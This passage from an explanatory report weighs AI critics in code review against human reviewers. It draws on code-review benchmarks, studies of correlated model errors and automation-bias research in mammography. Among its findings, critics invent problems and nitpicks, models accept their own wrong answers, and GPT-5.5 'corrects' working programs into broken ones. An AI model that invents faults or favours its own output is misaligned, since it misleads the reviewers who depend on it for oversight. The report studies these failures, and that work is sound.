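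Newer models have improved most on the bugs that people miss. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, found 59.1% of the bugs humans had caught and 36.4% of those they had missed. Opus 5 scored about 20 points higher on the first group and 28 points higher on the second. Counting only the top finding, the gains were 3 and 9 points, so Opus 5's longer lists do not explain the difference.

People and critics also tend to find different kinds of bug. Yang and colleagues found that humans were relatively better at catching maintainability problems and worse at severe bugs and reliability problems. A team whose worst failures are crashes therefore has more to gain from such a critic than one that mainly worries about code becoming hard to change.

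Performance dropped by up to 25.5% on another 800 tasks, from two very large private repositories at one company. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source tasks. Finding the rest required knowledge of other files, the project or how the program behaves when it runs. The 64.2% may therefore not apply to what a team's own reviewers miss in a large private code base.

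Misleading text in the work can also cause the critic and the reviewer to miss the same fault. In one task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a code comment and the description of the change both stated what the code was meant to do, but the code did something else. Every model endorsed the faulty condition. A human reviewer who trusts the same comment will miss the same bug, even if the reviewer differs from the models in other ways.

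### When people and models comment on different things

Studies that compare all review comments, not just bugs, find much less overlap. Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026), in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, sampled 240 pull requests and found 447 human comments recommending improvements across 179 of them. They had ChatGPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model, review the same code. It made the same recommendation in 45 cases (10%), or 103 (23%) counting partial matches.

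Low overlap alone doesn't show that the two complement each other well, because a critic that wrote random remarks would also overlap very little with human reviewers. The value lies in the comments that people did not make. Of the 269 such comments that the researchers felt able to judge, 43% were meaningful and 25% were not. The rest were generic, such as requests to double-check the change. In one meaningful comment, the critic pointed out a mistake that the human reviewer had missed. Code meant to shorten two lists of web domains saved the second list under the name of the first.

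The age of the model explains only part of the gap between this 10% and the 79.6% in CRBugBench, because the two studies also count different things. Of the 447 human comments, 266 suggested refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. The same code can prompt many reasonable suggestions of that kind, so two reviewers are less likely to make the same one than to find the same bug.

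Recent critics also do badly where the reviewer's task is mostly judgement. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examines reviews of the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work in a project. Three AI reviewers recovered between 1.3% and 3.9% of 1,912 concerns raised by people. People often commented on what was missing from a file, while the AI reviewers wrote more about formatting. At least 96% of the human concerns would block nothing under a both-flag rule, where the critic's approval is enough for a file to pass, but all of them would still count under an either-flag rule.

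### When the critic and the author are the same model

If a model wrote the work, the critic can also share that model's blind spots. The remaining faults are ones the author model missed while writing, and a critic built on the same model may miss them too. Its detection rate on this work could then be well below its rate on faults from other sources.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) tests this with questions about medical images. Models judged answers without knowing which model had written them. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models, even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how readily judges accepted each model's mistakes.

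Using a different model is the obvious remedy, but the critic also has to be good enough. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models write solutions to 116 programming problems. A critic then read each solution, without running it, and returned a final version. The table shows the share of programs that passed the tests.

| Author | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
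|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own work considerably, so a critic can be useful even when it is the same model as the author. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired 3 and broke 13, because it was the weaker programmer and because no one checked its corrections before they took effect. A person who read its objections first might have rejected some of the corrections that broke programs.

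Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared pairs of critics on 150 errors planted in 30 documents and programs written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model together found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%, or 85 errors, which is fewer than the 96 expected from their separate results if the two reviews missed errors independently. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant, so much of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better critic. The study is small, and Claude's reviews can't be checked because their records lack the original output.

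### How alike different models are

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, where random choice would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even across companies. A model used as a critic therefore marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself.

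Comparing errors fairly requires some care, because two accurate models will agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means both models are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each 90% accurate would agree on 82% of items by chance (81% both right, 1% both wrong). If they instead agree on 91%, their error consistency is a moderate 0.5, and they are both wrong on 5.5% of items, more than five times the rate expected by chance.

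Goel and colleagues refine the measure to include which wrong answer each model favours and how strongly. Across 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the analysis controlled for accuracy. Both results are correlations, so they do not show what makes the models alike.

The trend has continued in stronger models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), two fact-checking models from different families had an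 error consistency of 0.78, compared with 0.52 for two models of different sizes from the same family. The fact that a critic comes from a different company is therefore weak evidence that it will catch different faults.

These experiments measure overlap between models, which may be very different from the overlap between a model and a person. They matter most to a team that wants to add a second critic or treat agreement between critics as confirmation. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected votes from 28 models on four tasks, including code review, and estimated the correlation between the underlying scores that would produce such votes. The median correlation was 1.00 for repeated runs of one model. The average correlation for openly available models from different families was about 0.58 on good items and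 0.60 on bad ones.

Under their model, two critics that each miss 30% of faults would miss 9% in common if they were independent, and about 17% if their correlation were 0.6. With a correlation of 1, they would miss the same 30%, and the second critic would add nothing.

Combining strong and weak models reduces the overlap in their errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small, openly available ones. But the weak models also add errors. On one of the study's two question sets, a majority vote among the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a vote among eleven models of mixed strength. On the other set, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed group was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the leading models.

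## What changes when the reviewer reads the critique before deciding?

In the advisory arrangement, the reviewer's error rates can vary from item to item, depending on the critique. A critique can draw the reviewer's attention to one function and away from the rest of the code change, and it can alter how much evidence the reviewer wants before calling something a fault.

### Faults the critic flags and faults it passes over

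To see the effect of a critique, one has to split the faulty items into those the critic flags and those it passes over. The reviewer will probably catch more of the flagged faults than before and fewer of the others. Call the rise in the reviewer's detection rate on flagged faults the gain, and the fall on passed-over faults the loss. If C is the critic's detection rate, then:

change in the reviewer's detection rate = C × gain − (1 − C) × loss

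Suppose the reviewer alone catches 60% of the faults that the critique flags and 60% of those it doesn't. After reading the critique, the reviewer catches 90% of the flagged faults and 30% of the others, so the gain and the loss are both 30 percentage points.

| Critic's detection rate | Flagged faults caught | Passed-over faults caught | Total caught out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 72 |
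| 50% | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 60 |
| 30% | 27 of 30 | 21 of 70 | 48 |

The reviewer alone would catch 60. The reviewer responds to all three critics in the same way, yet the 70% critic adds 12 catches and the 30% critic costs 12. The critic breaks even when

C = loss / (gain + loss)

which is 50% here. If reading the critique cost the reviewer only 10 points on the passed-over faults, a critic that found 25% of faults would be good enough. If the loss stayed at 30 points but the gain was only 10, the critic would have to find 75%.

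With the 70% critic, the either-flag rule would have caught 88 faults instead of 72. Of the 16 additional faults, the critic flagged seven that the reviewer dismissed and missed nine that the reviewer would have found alone.

When the critic and the reviewer miss many of the same faults, the critic can help less, but it can also do less harm if the reviewer relaxes when it reports nothing. If their errors are independent, the 70% critic flags 28 faults that the reviewer would miss and passes over 18 that the reviewer would catch. In the overlapping example from the previous section, those numbers are 15 and 5.

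### The same split for sound items

The reviewer may stop more sound items when the critic falsely flags them, and may let more items through when the critique is clean. In the running example, the critic flags 180 of the 900 sound items. Suppose a reviewer working alone wrongly stops 5% of both the flagged and the unflagged sound items, but one who has read the critique wrongly stops 25% of the flagged ones and 2% of the rest.

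| | Flagged sound items stopped | Other sound items stopped | Total false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 9 of 180 | 36 of 720 | 45 |
| Reviewer with critique | 45 of 180 | 14 of 720 | 59 |

With the critic that finds 70% of faults, the team now makes 12 more catches and 14 more false blocks. This is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 1.2 times as bad as a false block, whereas the threshold for the automatic veto was 6.1. With a critic that finds only 30% of faults and has the same false-flag rate, the team makes 12 fewer catches and 14 more false blocks, so it is worse off however bad a miss is relative to a false block.

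Unlike the two fixed rules, an advisory critic can make both kinds of error more common or both rarer. If the reviewer wrongly blocked only 15% of the flagged sound items, false blocks would total 41, fewer than the reviewer makes alone, and the 12 extra catches would remain.

### Trusting silence and accepting false flags

Researchers who study automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine instead of checking for oneself, distinguish two errors. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses a fault because the critic reported nothing. In an error of commission, the reviewer blocks a sound item because the critic wrongly flagged it. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) notes that misses and false alarms both increase when software for detecting cancer in mammograms (breast X-rays) gets a case wrong.

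In the example with the 70% critic, the reviewer misses nine more faults by trusting the critic's silence and wrongly blocks 36 more sound items by trusting its false flags. Trusting the critic also helps the reviewer catch 21 more of the faults it flags and avoid wrongly blocking 22 sound items. A reviewer who learned to disregard the critic completely would lose these benefits too.

Errors of omission are hard to spot in a single case. A reviewer who misses a fault after reading a critique that reported none might have missed it anyway, and usually can't tell whether the critique caused the miss. Measuring how many misses the critique caused requires comparing these reviews with unaided reviews of the same or similar items.

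The error can arise while the reviewer is searching or afterwards, when they judge what they found. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* suggests that a mark on a mammogram draws people to one area and leaves them less thorough elsewhere. But in one of its experiments, people were also more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign mass when the mark was wrong, so the marks seem to have affected how people judged masses they had already found. Similarly, in code review, telling a programmer to read every line would not help if they notice an odd condition but decide it must be fine because the critic, which read the same lines, didn't mention it.

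### How far the reviewer should move

Reviewers are right to defer somewhat to the critic, because both its flags and its silence are evidence. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed the general problem in factories, cockpits and power-plant control rooms, where an automatic alarm alerts a person who then checks the data and decides. They used signal detection theory, in which each judge receives evidence of varying strength and reports a problem when it exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more problems but also produces more false alarms. In their model, the alarm and the person observe noisy, partly correlated evidence.

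Designers usually set an alarm's threshold for the best balance of detections and false alarms from the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods show that this setting isn't best for the alarm and its operator together. Their combined performance depends heavily on how the operator uses the alarm, and Sorkin and Woods conclude that adjusting the alarm to the operator's workload can improve performance greatly. A critic tuned for the best benchmark score may therefore be badly tuned for the people who read its critiques.

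The same theory can show how much the reviewer in the running example should defer to the critic. This assumes that the evidence follows normal distributions with equal spread, that the reviewer's and critic's errors are independent, and that the reviewer learns only whether the critic flagged the item. The critic flags 70% of faulty items and 20% of sound ones, so a flag is 3.5 times as likely on a faulty item as on a sound one. The absence of a flag is 0.375 times as likely (30% against 80%). The reviewer should therefore require less evidence to block a flagged item and more to block an unflagged one. In the table, a miss counts as much as 2.4 false blocks, the ratio at which the reviewer's solo threshold is the right one.

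| Change in the reviewer's threshold | Catch rate on flagged faults | Catch rate on passed-over faults | Faults caught | False blocks | Total cost, in false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ignores the critic) | 60% | 60% | 60 | 45 | 141 |
| Half the correct change | 72% | 50% | 65 | 37 | 121 |
| Correct change | 82% | 40% | 69 | 40 | 114 |
| Twice the correct change | 94% | 22% | 72 | 70 | 136 |
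| Three times the correct change | 99% | 10% | 72 | 114 | 181 |

Even a reviewer who uses the critic perfectly catches only 40% of the faults the critic misses, down from 60%. So a drop in this catch rate doesn't prove that the reviewer is using the critic badly. The drop has to be weighed against the extra faults caught and the false blocks avoided.

Deferring too little also does much less harm here than deferring too much. Making half the correct change in threshold gives about three quarters of the possible benefit, while making three times the correct change is worse than ignoring the critic. According to *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), earlier research suggests that people move their threshold in the right direction but not far enough. Reviewers who responded to critics this way would lose little. But when the critic and the reviewer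 tend to make the same errors, the critic's opinion adds less new evidence, so the correct change is smaller and easier to overshoot.

A reviewer can also make both mistakes, distrusting the critic's flags and assuming that whatever it doesn't flag is correct. A reviewer who accepts only 70% of the critic's correct flags and catches 20% of the faults it misses will catch 55 out of 100 faults. Alone, the reviewer would have caught 60 and the critic 70.

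### Computer prompts in mammography

Radiologists have worked with an error-prone assistant for longer than programmers have. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and the radiologist then decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. American regulators approved it in 1998, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. The marks come without explanation, so they are much cruder than a written critique, but the radiologist, like a reviewer reading a critique, must judge whether each flagged problem is real.

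In a British trial, 50 radiologists and other trained readers examined 180 cases, once with the computer's marks and once without. On average, the marks made no significant difference to how many cancers the readers caught or how many healthy women they called back. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) looked at individual decisions and found that readers had changed about 28% of them between the two readings. Some of those changes are ordinary inconsistency, since experts often judge the same case differently the second time.

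The trial contained too few cancers that the software had missed, so Alberdi and colleagues built a set of 60 cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had missed. Twenty readers from the trial judged these cases with the software's marks. The results were so poor that the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge the same cases without the marks. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

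| Cases | With marks | Without marks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers, marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| 12 healthy cases, marked | 92% | 87% |
| 18 healthy cases, no marks | 94% | 88% |

Overall, readers given the marks caught 52% of the cancers, and readers without them caught 68%. The gap was largest for unmarked cancers, as one would expect if readers took the absence of a mark as a sign of health. Readers given the marks also cleared more of the unmarked healthy cases, which fits the same explanation.

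The researchers didn't assign readers to the two groups at random, and the readers with marks did slightly worse even on correctly marked cancers, though that difference could be chance. They may have been weaker readers to begin with. If they were nine points weaker throughout, that would still explain only nine points of the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Without those six, the figures for unmarked cancers were 33% for readers with marks and 54% for readers without them.

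Marks in the wrong place did not protect readers from missing a cancer. Counting every flag on a faulty item as correct therefore overstates the gain when a person reads the critique before deciding. A comment about naming in a file that also contains a security hole may not make the reviewer any more likely to find the hole, so the gain should include only flags that point to a real fault.

The readers also had good reason to trust the software when it marked nothing. In the earlier trial, each set of 60 cases contained only one or two unmarked cancers, alongside six to eleven unmarked healthy cases. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers. Nobody told the readers about the change, and many didn't notice. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful because there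 were fewer distracting ones. A code critic that makes fewer comments after an update could likewise seem better to its users while it misses more faults.

### Which readers the prompts helped and hurt

The average effect in the British trial also hid differences between readers. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, returned to its data, which are unusually informative because every reader saw every case both ways. For any group of cancers:

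change in detection rate = share of decisions the marks put right − share they put wrong

An average of zero can therefore mean that the marks did nothing, or that they helped and hindered equally often.

The researchers scored each reader's unaided skill as the share of cancers the reader called back minus the share of healthy cases called back. They classed a cancer as difficult if at least half of the readers missed it without help. With the marks, the 44 less skilled readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easy cancers, or about 0.7 more cancers each, while the six most skilled readers caught 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult ones, or about 2.2 fewer each.

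The software had correctly marked 37 of the 45 easy cancers but only 4 of the 15 difficult ones (27%). It could help little with the easy cancers, because even the less skilled readers already found about 90% of them. The best readers found 40% of the difficult cancers alone, so trusting the software could make them miss some they would otherwise have found. A strong reviewer faces much the same risk when working with a critic that finds mainly easy bugs.

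The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it looks. The researchers chose the cutoffs between groups after seeing the results, and one group had only six people. Readers selected for high unaided scores will also tend to score lower the next time, with or without marks. Povyakalo and colleagues think this effect was small, because a reader's skill score was only weakly related to the share of cancers they caught.

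### What happened in ordinary clinics

In routine practice, the software showed no sign of the large benefit people had hoped for. After seven American facilities introduced it between 1998 and 2002, their detection rate rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, which could be chance, but the share of healthy women they correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies became 19.7% more frequent. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes a later study, from 2011, in which radiologists likewise called back more healthy women and found no more cancers.

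These readers seem to have erred mainly by accepting false flags, whereas those of Alberdi and colleagues erred mainly by trusting the software when it marked nothing. One possible reason is how often the software marked something. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* had 19 radiologists read 120 cases, and the software marked 82% of the cases without cancer, so the radiologists rarely saw a clean result. The software mostly made them more willing to call women back, which raised the share of cancers they caught from 32.2% to 42.1% and the share of healthy women they called back from 16.9% to 23.9%.

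*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms that radiologists read with detection software and 129,807 that they read without it. Radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, and correctly cleared 91.6% and 91.4% of healthy women. They found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women in both cases. The results did not improve when the researchers excluded each radiologist's first year with the software, so inexperience with it does not explain the lack of benefit.

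The 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software detected 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. This comparison removes differences in skill between users and non-users, but it includes few cancers. These radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without the software, which would include about 230 cancers at the study's average rate. The 6.3-point gap amounts to about 15 of those cancers. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result.

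The number of false marks may also explain why the correct ones added so little. On the most optimistic estimate, the software would reveal one otherwise missed cancer per 1,000 women while making 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. At that rate, a radiologist has to dismiss nearly every mark and will easily dismiss the one that matters. The software can therefore have a respectable detection rate on its own and still produce almost no gain when a radiologist uses it.

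### Newer AI and wrong suggestions

Modern systems find more cancers than the old software, but people still follow the AI when it is wrong. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten British screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience judged 60 mammograms while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Six weeks later they judged the same cases with marks from a commercial AI system. On 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. The readers also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47.

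All the AI-assisted readings came second, so the design can't fully separate the effect of the AI from that of a repeat reading. But having seen a case before seems more likely to help than to cause such a large drop in detection. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the readers' gaze changed only on cases the AI got wrong. Their gaze changed little while detection fell sharply, which suggests that they looked at some of the cancers and judged them harmless.

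On 14 healthy cases where the AI wrongly marked something, readers correctly cleared 39% with its help and 21% without it, the opposite of what the term "error of commission" would suggest. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these cases, in which the AI marked three places and gave them suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something in this case without the AI, and only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them. If so, a code critic that labels a real security hole "minor" could do more harm than one that doesn't mention it, because the label gives a reviewer who has noticed the problem a reason to dismiss it.

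Whether the AI makes screening worse overall depends on how many cancers it misses and how much it helps readers find the rest. If it missed 10% of cancers, the 32-point loss on those would lower the total detection rate by 3.2 points, and a gain of 3.6 points on the other 90% would make up for it. If it missed 30%, the readers would need a gain of almost 14 points on the rest. The researchers wanted to study missed cancers, so 14 of the 40 cancers in the test set were ones the AI had missed, a far larger share than a good system would miss in practice.

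Other experiments have found a net benefit. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* reports that radiologists were more accurate on average with AI when reading 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes a study in which AI helped general radiologists find a larger share of cancers, bringing them closer to the level of breast specialists. Less specialised readers miss more of the cancers that a good system can find, so they have more to gain from its flags.

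They may also be easier to mislead. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The supposed AI system suggested the correct category for the first ten, to build trust, and the wrong one for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
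|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists saw a suggestion on every case, so nobody knows how they would have done alone. The 60-point gap in these figures therefore doesn't measure how much the AI lowered accuracy, though people often quote it that way. With 28 correct suggestions and 12 wrong ones, the inexperienced group was right about 62% of the time overall. The advice helped them if they would have scored lower unaided, and harmed them if they would have scored higher. The experiment does clearly show that even very experienced readers gave different answers depending on the suggestion.

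Reviewers also accept smaller errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment by Pesapane's group in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, which made them wrong but still plausible. The radiologists followed the altered advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before forming their own view, and in 33.9% when they saw it afterwards. When the system added a heat map of the areas that had influenced its rating, they followed wrong advice about half as often. Since the heat maps always came in the last round, practice may explain part of the improvement.

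The same problem occurs outside mammography. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. It also cites a study of pathologists whose overall performance improved with an AI assistant, although they followed its wrong suggestions on hard cases. Their gains on the other cases outweighed this loss, so it would not have shown up in a single accuracy figure.

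All these systems gave marks, scores or categories, while an AI critic writes sentences. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, confident language makes people more likely to accept wrong advice, but notes that none of the studies it reviewed tested this directly. Written reasons could also help reviewers reject wrong advice. If the critic claims that a particular input crashes the program, the reviewer can run the program on that input and reject the claim if it doesn't crash. This only helps with false flags, because when the critic reports nothing there is no argument to check, so better explanations can't do much about errors of omission.

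### When the AI reads separately or sorts the cases

Recent screening programmes have had better results, often with designs that do more than show marks to a single radiologist. European programmes normally have two people read every mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI sorted the cases, and about 90% went to one reader instead of two. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* compiles figures from this trial and two national programmes.

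| | Cancers found per 1,000 women, without and with AI | False alarms or callbacks, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI (Sweden) | 5.1 and 6.1 | False alarms 1.5% and 1.5% |
| PRAIM (Germany) | 5.7 and 6.7 | Callbacks 3.83% and 3.74% |
| Danish national programme | 7.0 and 8.2 | False alarms 2.39% and 1.63% |

The reading workload also fell, by 44.3% in Sweden and 33.5% in Denmark. Sorting leaves some cases with less human attention, much as a reviewer pays less attention after a critique that lists no problems. But the programme sets this reduction in advance and can measure the result, whereas nobody records when an individual reader's attention drifts.

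These results do not prove that sorting is better than showing marks. The algorithms are much newer than the software in the American studies, and a system that misses fewer cancers does less harm by leaving cancers unflagged, whether it is used to sort or to show marks. The German and Danish figures also come from routine practice, where the groups with and without AI may have differed in other ways.

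In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, AI replaced the second of two radiologists, and the AI and the first radiologist gave separate opinions. According to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, this halved the number of human readings and found about as many cancers as before (a ratio of 1.02), but sent 38% more cases to arbitration, where people settle disagreements. Separate readings keep the first radiologist's judgement free of the AI's influence, but whoever arbitrates sees both opinions.

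In the same paper, a second reader saw a first opinion that came from either an AI or a person. Final accuracy was lower with the AI (80.8% against 85.0%), mainly because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers had chosen. But when the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of deciding correctly were about twice as high if it had come from the AI, so these readers deferred less to a mistaken AI than to a mistaken colleague. A team that already shows reviewers each other's comments should therefore compare reviewers who see the AI critique with reviewers who see a colleague's comments, as well as with reviewers who work alone.

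## What have experiments on code review found?

Researchers have run far fewer controlled experiments on code reviewers than on radiologists. Two studies from 2024 compared people who had an AI critique with people who didn't, and their results appear to conflict. Contractors at OpenAI wrote more thorough critiques of ChatGPT's code when they started from a model's comments. Professional developers in a university experiment found no more of the important faults with a critique than without one.

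### CriticGPT and the contractors

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on two kinds of bug in ChatGPT's answers to programming requests. Some were ChatGPT's own mistakes, which a rater had noticed. Contractors inserted the others and described each one as if they had found it in review. In one example, a Python function was supposed to return n separate empty lists. The contractor changed it to return `[[]] * n`, which contains n references to the same list, so a change to one appears in all of them.

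Neither the natural bugs nor the inserted ones are a representative sample of ChatGPT's mistakes. The test included a natural bug only if a person had already caught it, so these bugs tend to be easy for people to find. The inserted bugs were harder for people to find and more serious on average. The contractors who inserted them had access to a critic and were told to make sure it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.

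The contractors who wrote critiques had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per answer. Some worked alone and others started from CriticGPT's comments. Raters from the same pool then compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

Raters preferred critiques written by CriticGPT alone to those written by contractors alone in 63% of comparisons on natural bugs and more than 80% on inserted bugs. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors caught fewer mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know a particular library or because the bug was very hard.

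| Who wrote the critique | How often it was comprehensive | How often it contained invented problems or nitpicks |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Least often | Least often |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | About as often as CriticGPT | In between |
| CriticGPT alone | More often than a contractor alone | More often than either |

Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote critiques that were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented problems. The contractors therefore improved its critiques mostly by removing false comments, and added little to what it had found. The teams reported more real problems than contractors working alone, but also more invented ones.

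### Choosing between more catches and fewer inventions

A critic that makes more claims is more likely to mention any particular bug, and also more likely to invent one. OpenAI's researchers controlled this balance with a search method they call Force Sampling Beam Search. CriticGPT writes a critique by quoting a passage of code and commenting on it. The search forces it to begin further quotations, which produces a range of longer and shorter critiques, 28 samples for each answer. A second model, trained to predict which critiques raters prefer, then gives each one a rating. The search selects the critique with the highest total:

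total = predicted rating + length bonus × number of quoted passages

Suppose a critique with two comments has a predicted rating of 1.0 and one with five comments has 0.7. With a length bonus of 0.05 per comment, the totals are 1.10 and 0.95, so the search selects the short critique. With a bonus of 0.2, they are 1.4 and 1.7, so it selects the long one. A team can therefore change the bonus to get more or fewer comments without retraining the critic. At the setting McAleese and colleagues used for most results, critiques averaged four comments.

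The researchers plotted how comprehensive CriticGPT's critiques were against how well they avoided invented problems and nitpicks, at several settings. Teams of contractors and CriticGPT did better than CriticGPT alone at any of these settings. But the researchers didn't know which setting would be best for the raters who produce OpenAI's training data. Finding out would have meant collecting separate data and training a separate model for each setting, which they considered too expensive.

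### The second look at "flawless" answers

CriticGPT was used as a filter on ChatGPT answers that had been rated "flawless", most of which weren't about code. Reviewers substantially lowered the rating in 24% of second looks. In a separate test without critiques, a second rater gave a rating that low to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

The fourfold difference doesn't show how much a critique improves a person's judgement, because the two figures describe different sets of answers. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem. If those were a quarter of all answers, the 24% would amount to 6 in every 100, the same number second raters would find by rereading all 100 without help. The critic would have cut the reading by three quarters, but people wouldn't have found any more bad answers. If CriticGPT had reported problems in half of the answers, people would have found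 12 bad answers in every 100, twice as many as without critiques. Some of the 24% may also be good answers that people marked down because CriticGPT invented a problem.

### What OpenAI left unmeasured

OpenAI wanted better ratings so that it could train better models, but the study did not test whether critiques led to better models. A direct test would be to train one model on ratings made with critiques and another on ratings made without them, then compare the code they write. McAleese and colleagues instead assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model. But they noted that critics may remove some human biases and introduce new, consistent ones. Random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of ratings, but the model will learn a mistake that a critic leads every rater to make.

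Both test sets also consisted entirely of faulty code. The study shows that critiques of faulty code often contained invented problems, but not how often a reviewer with a critique would reject sound code. Without that rate, nobody can calculate whether catching more bugs is worth rejecting more sound code. The code was short, usually a single block, so the results provide little evidence about bugs that involve several files.

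### Developers who started from ChatGPT's review

The university experiment was closer to ordinary code review. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) used six programs of 75 to 528 lines, including a stopwatch, a to-do list and tic-tac-toe, each in both Java and Python. They planted 48 faults in the programs. Most made the code harder to maintain, and the rest made it do the wrong thing, such as one that made a number converter use base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

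Twenty-nine developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience wrote 72 reviews. They wrote a third of these without help, a third starting from a review by ChatGPT (based on GPT-4 at the time), and a third starting from a perfect review, which listed every planted fault and nothing else. The researchers wrote the perfect review themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developers it was automatically generated. Developers could keep, change or delete the comments they received and add their own.

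| | No critique | ChatGPT's critique | Perfect critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults named in the critique | – | 42% (mean) | 100% |
| Planted faults named in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Issues of any kind in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time per review (mean) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
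| Time per review (median) | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |

The developers found 50% of the planted faults with ChatGPT's help, the same as without it. They would have found 71%, or 1 − (1 − 0.50)(1 − 0.42), if they had searched as well as they did without help, accepted every correct comment, and missed faults independently of ChatGPT.

With 24 reviews per condition, that 50% is imprecise. In the researchers' statistical model, the estimated effect of ChatGPT's critique on the odds of finding a fault is almost exactly zero, but the standard error is large enough that the true effect could be anything from halving the odds to doubling them. Someone who finds 50% of faults alone could then find anywhere from about 33% to 66% with the critique. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because faults found or missed by the same developer aren't independent observations. A moderate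 gain or a moderate loss is possible, but the full gain to 71% looks unlikely.

### Where the expected gain went

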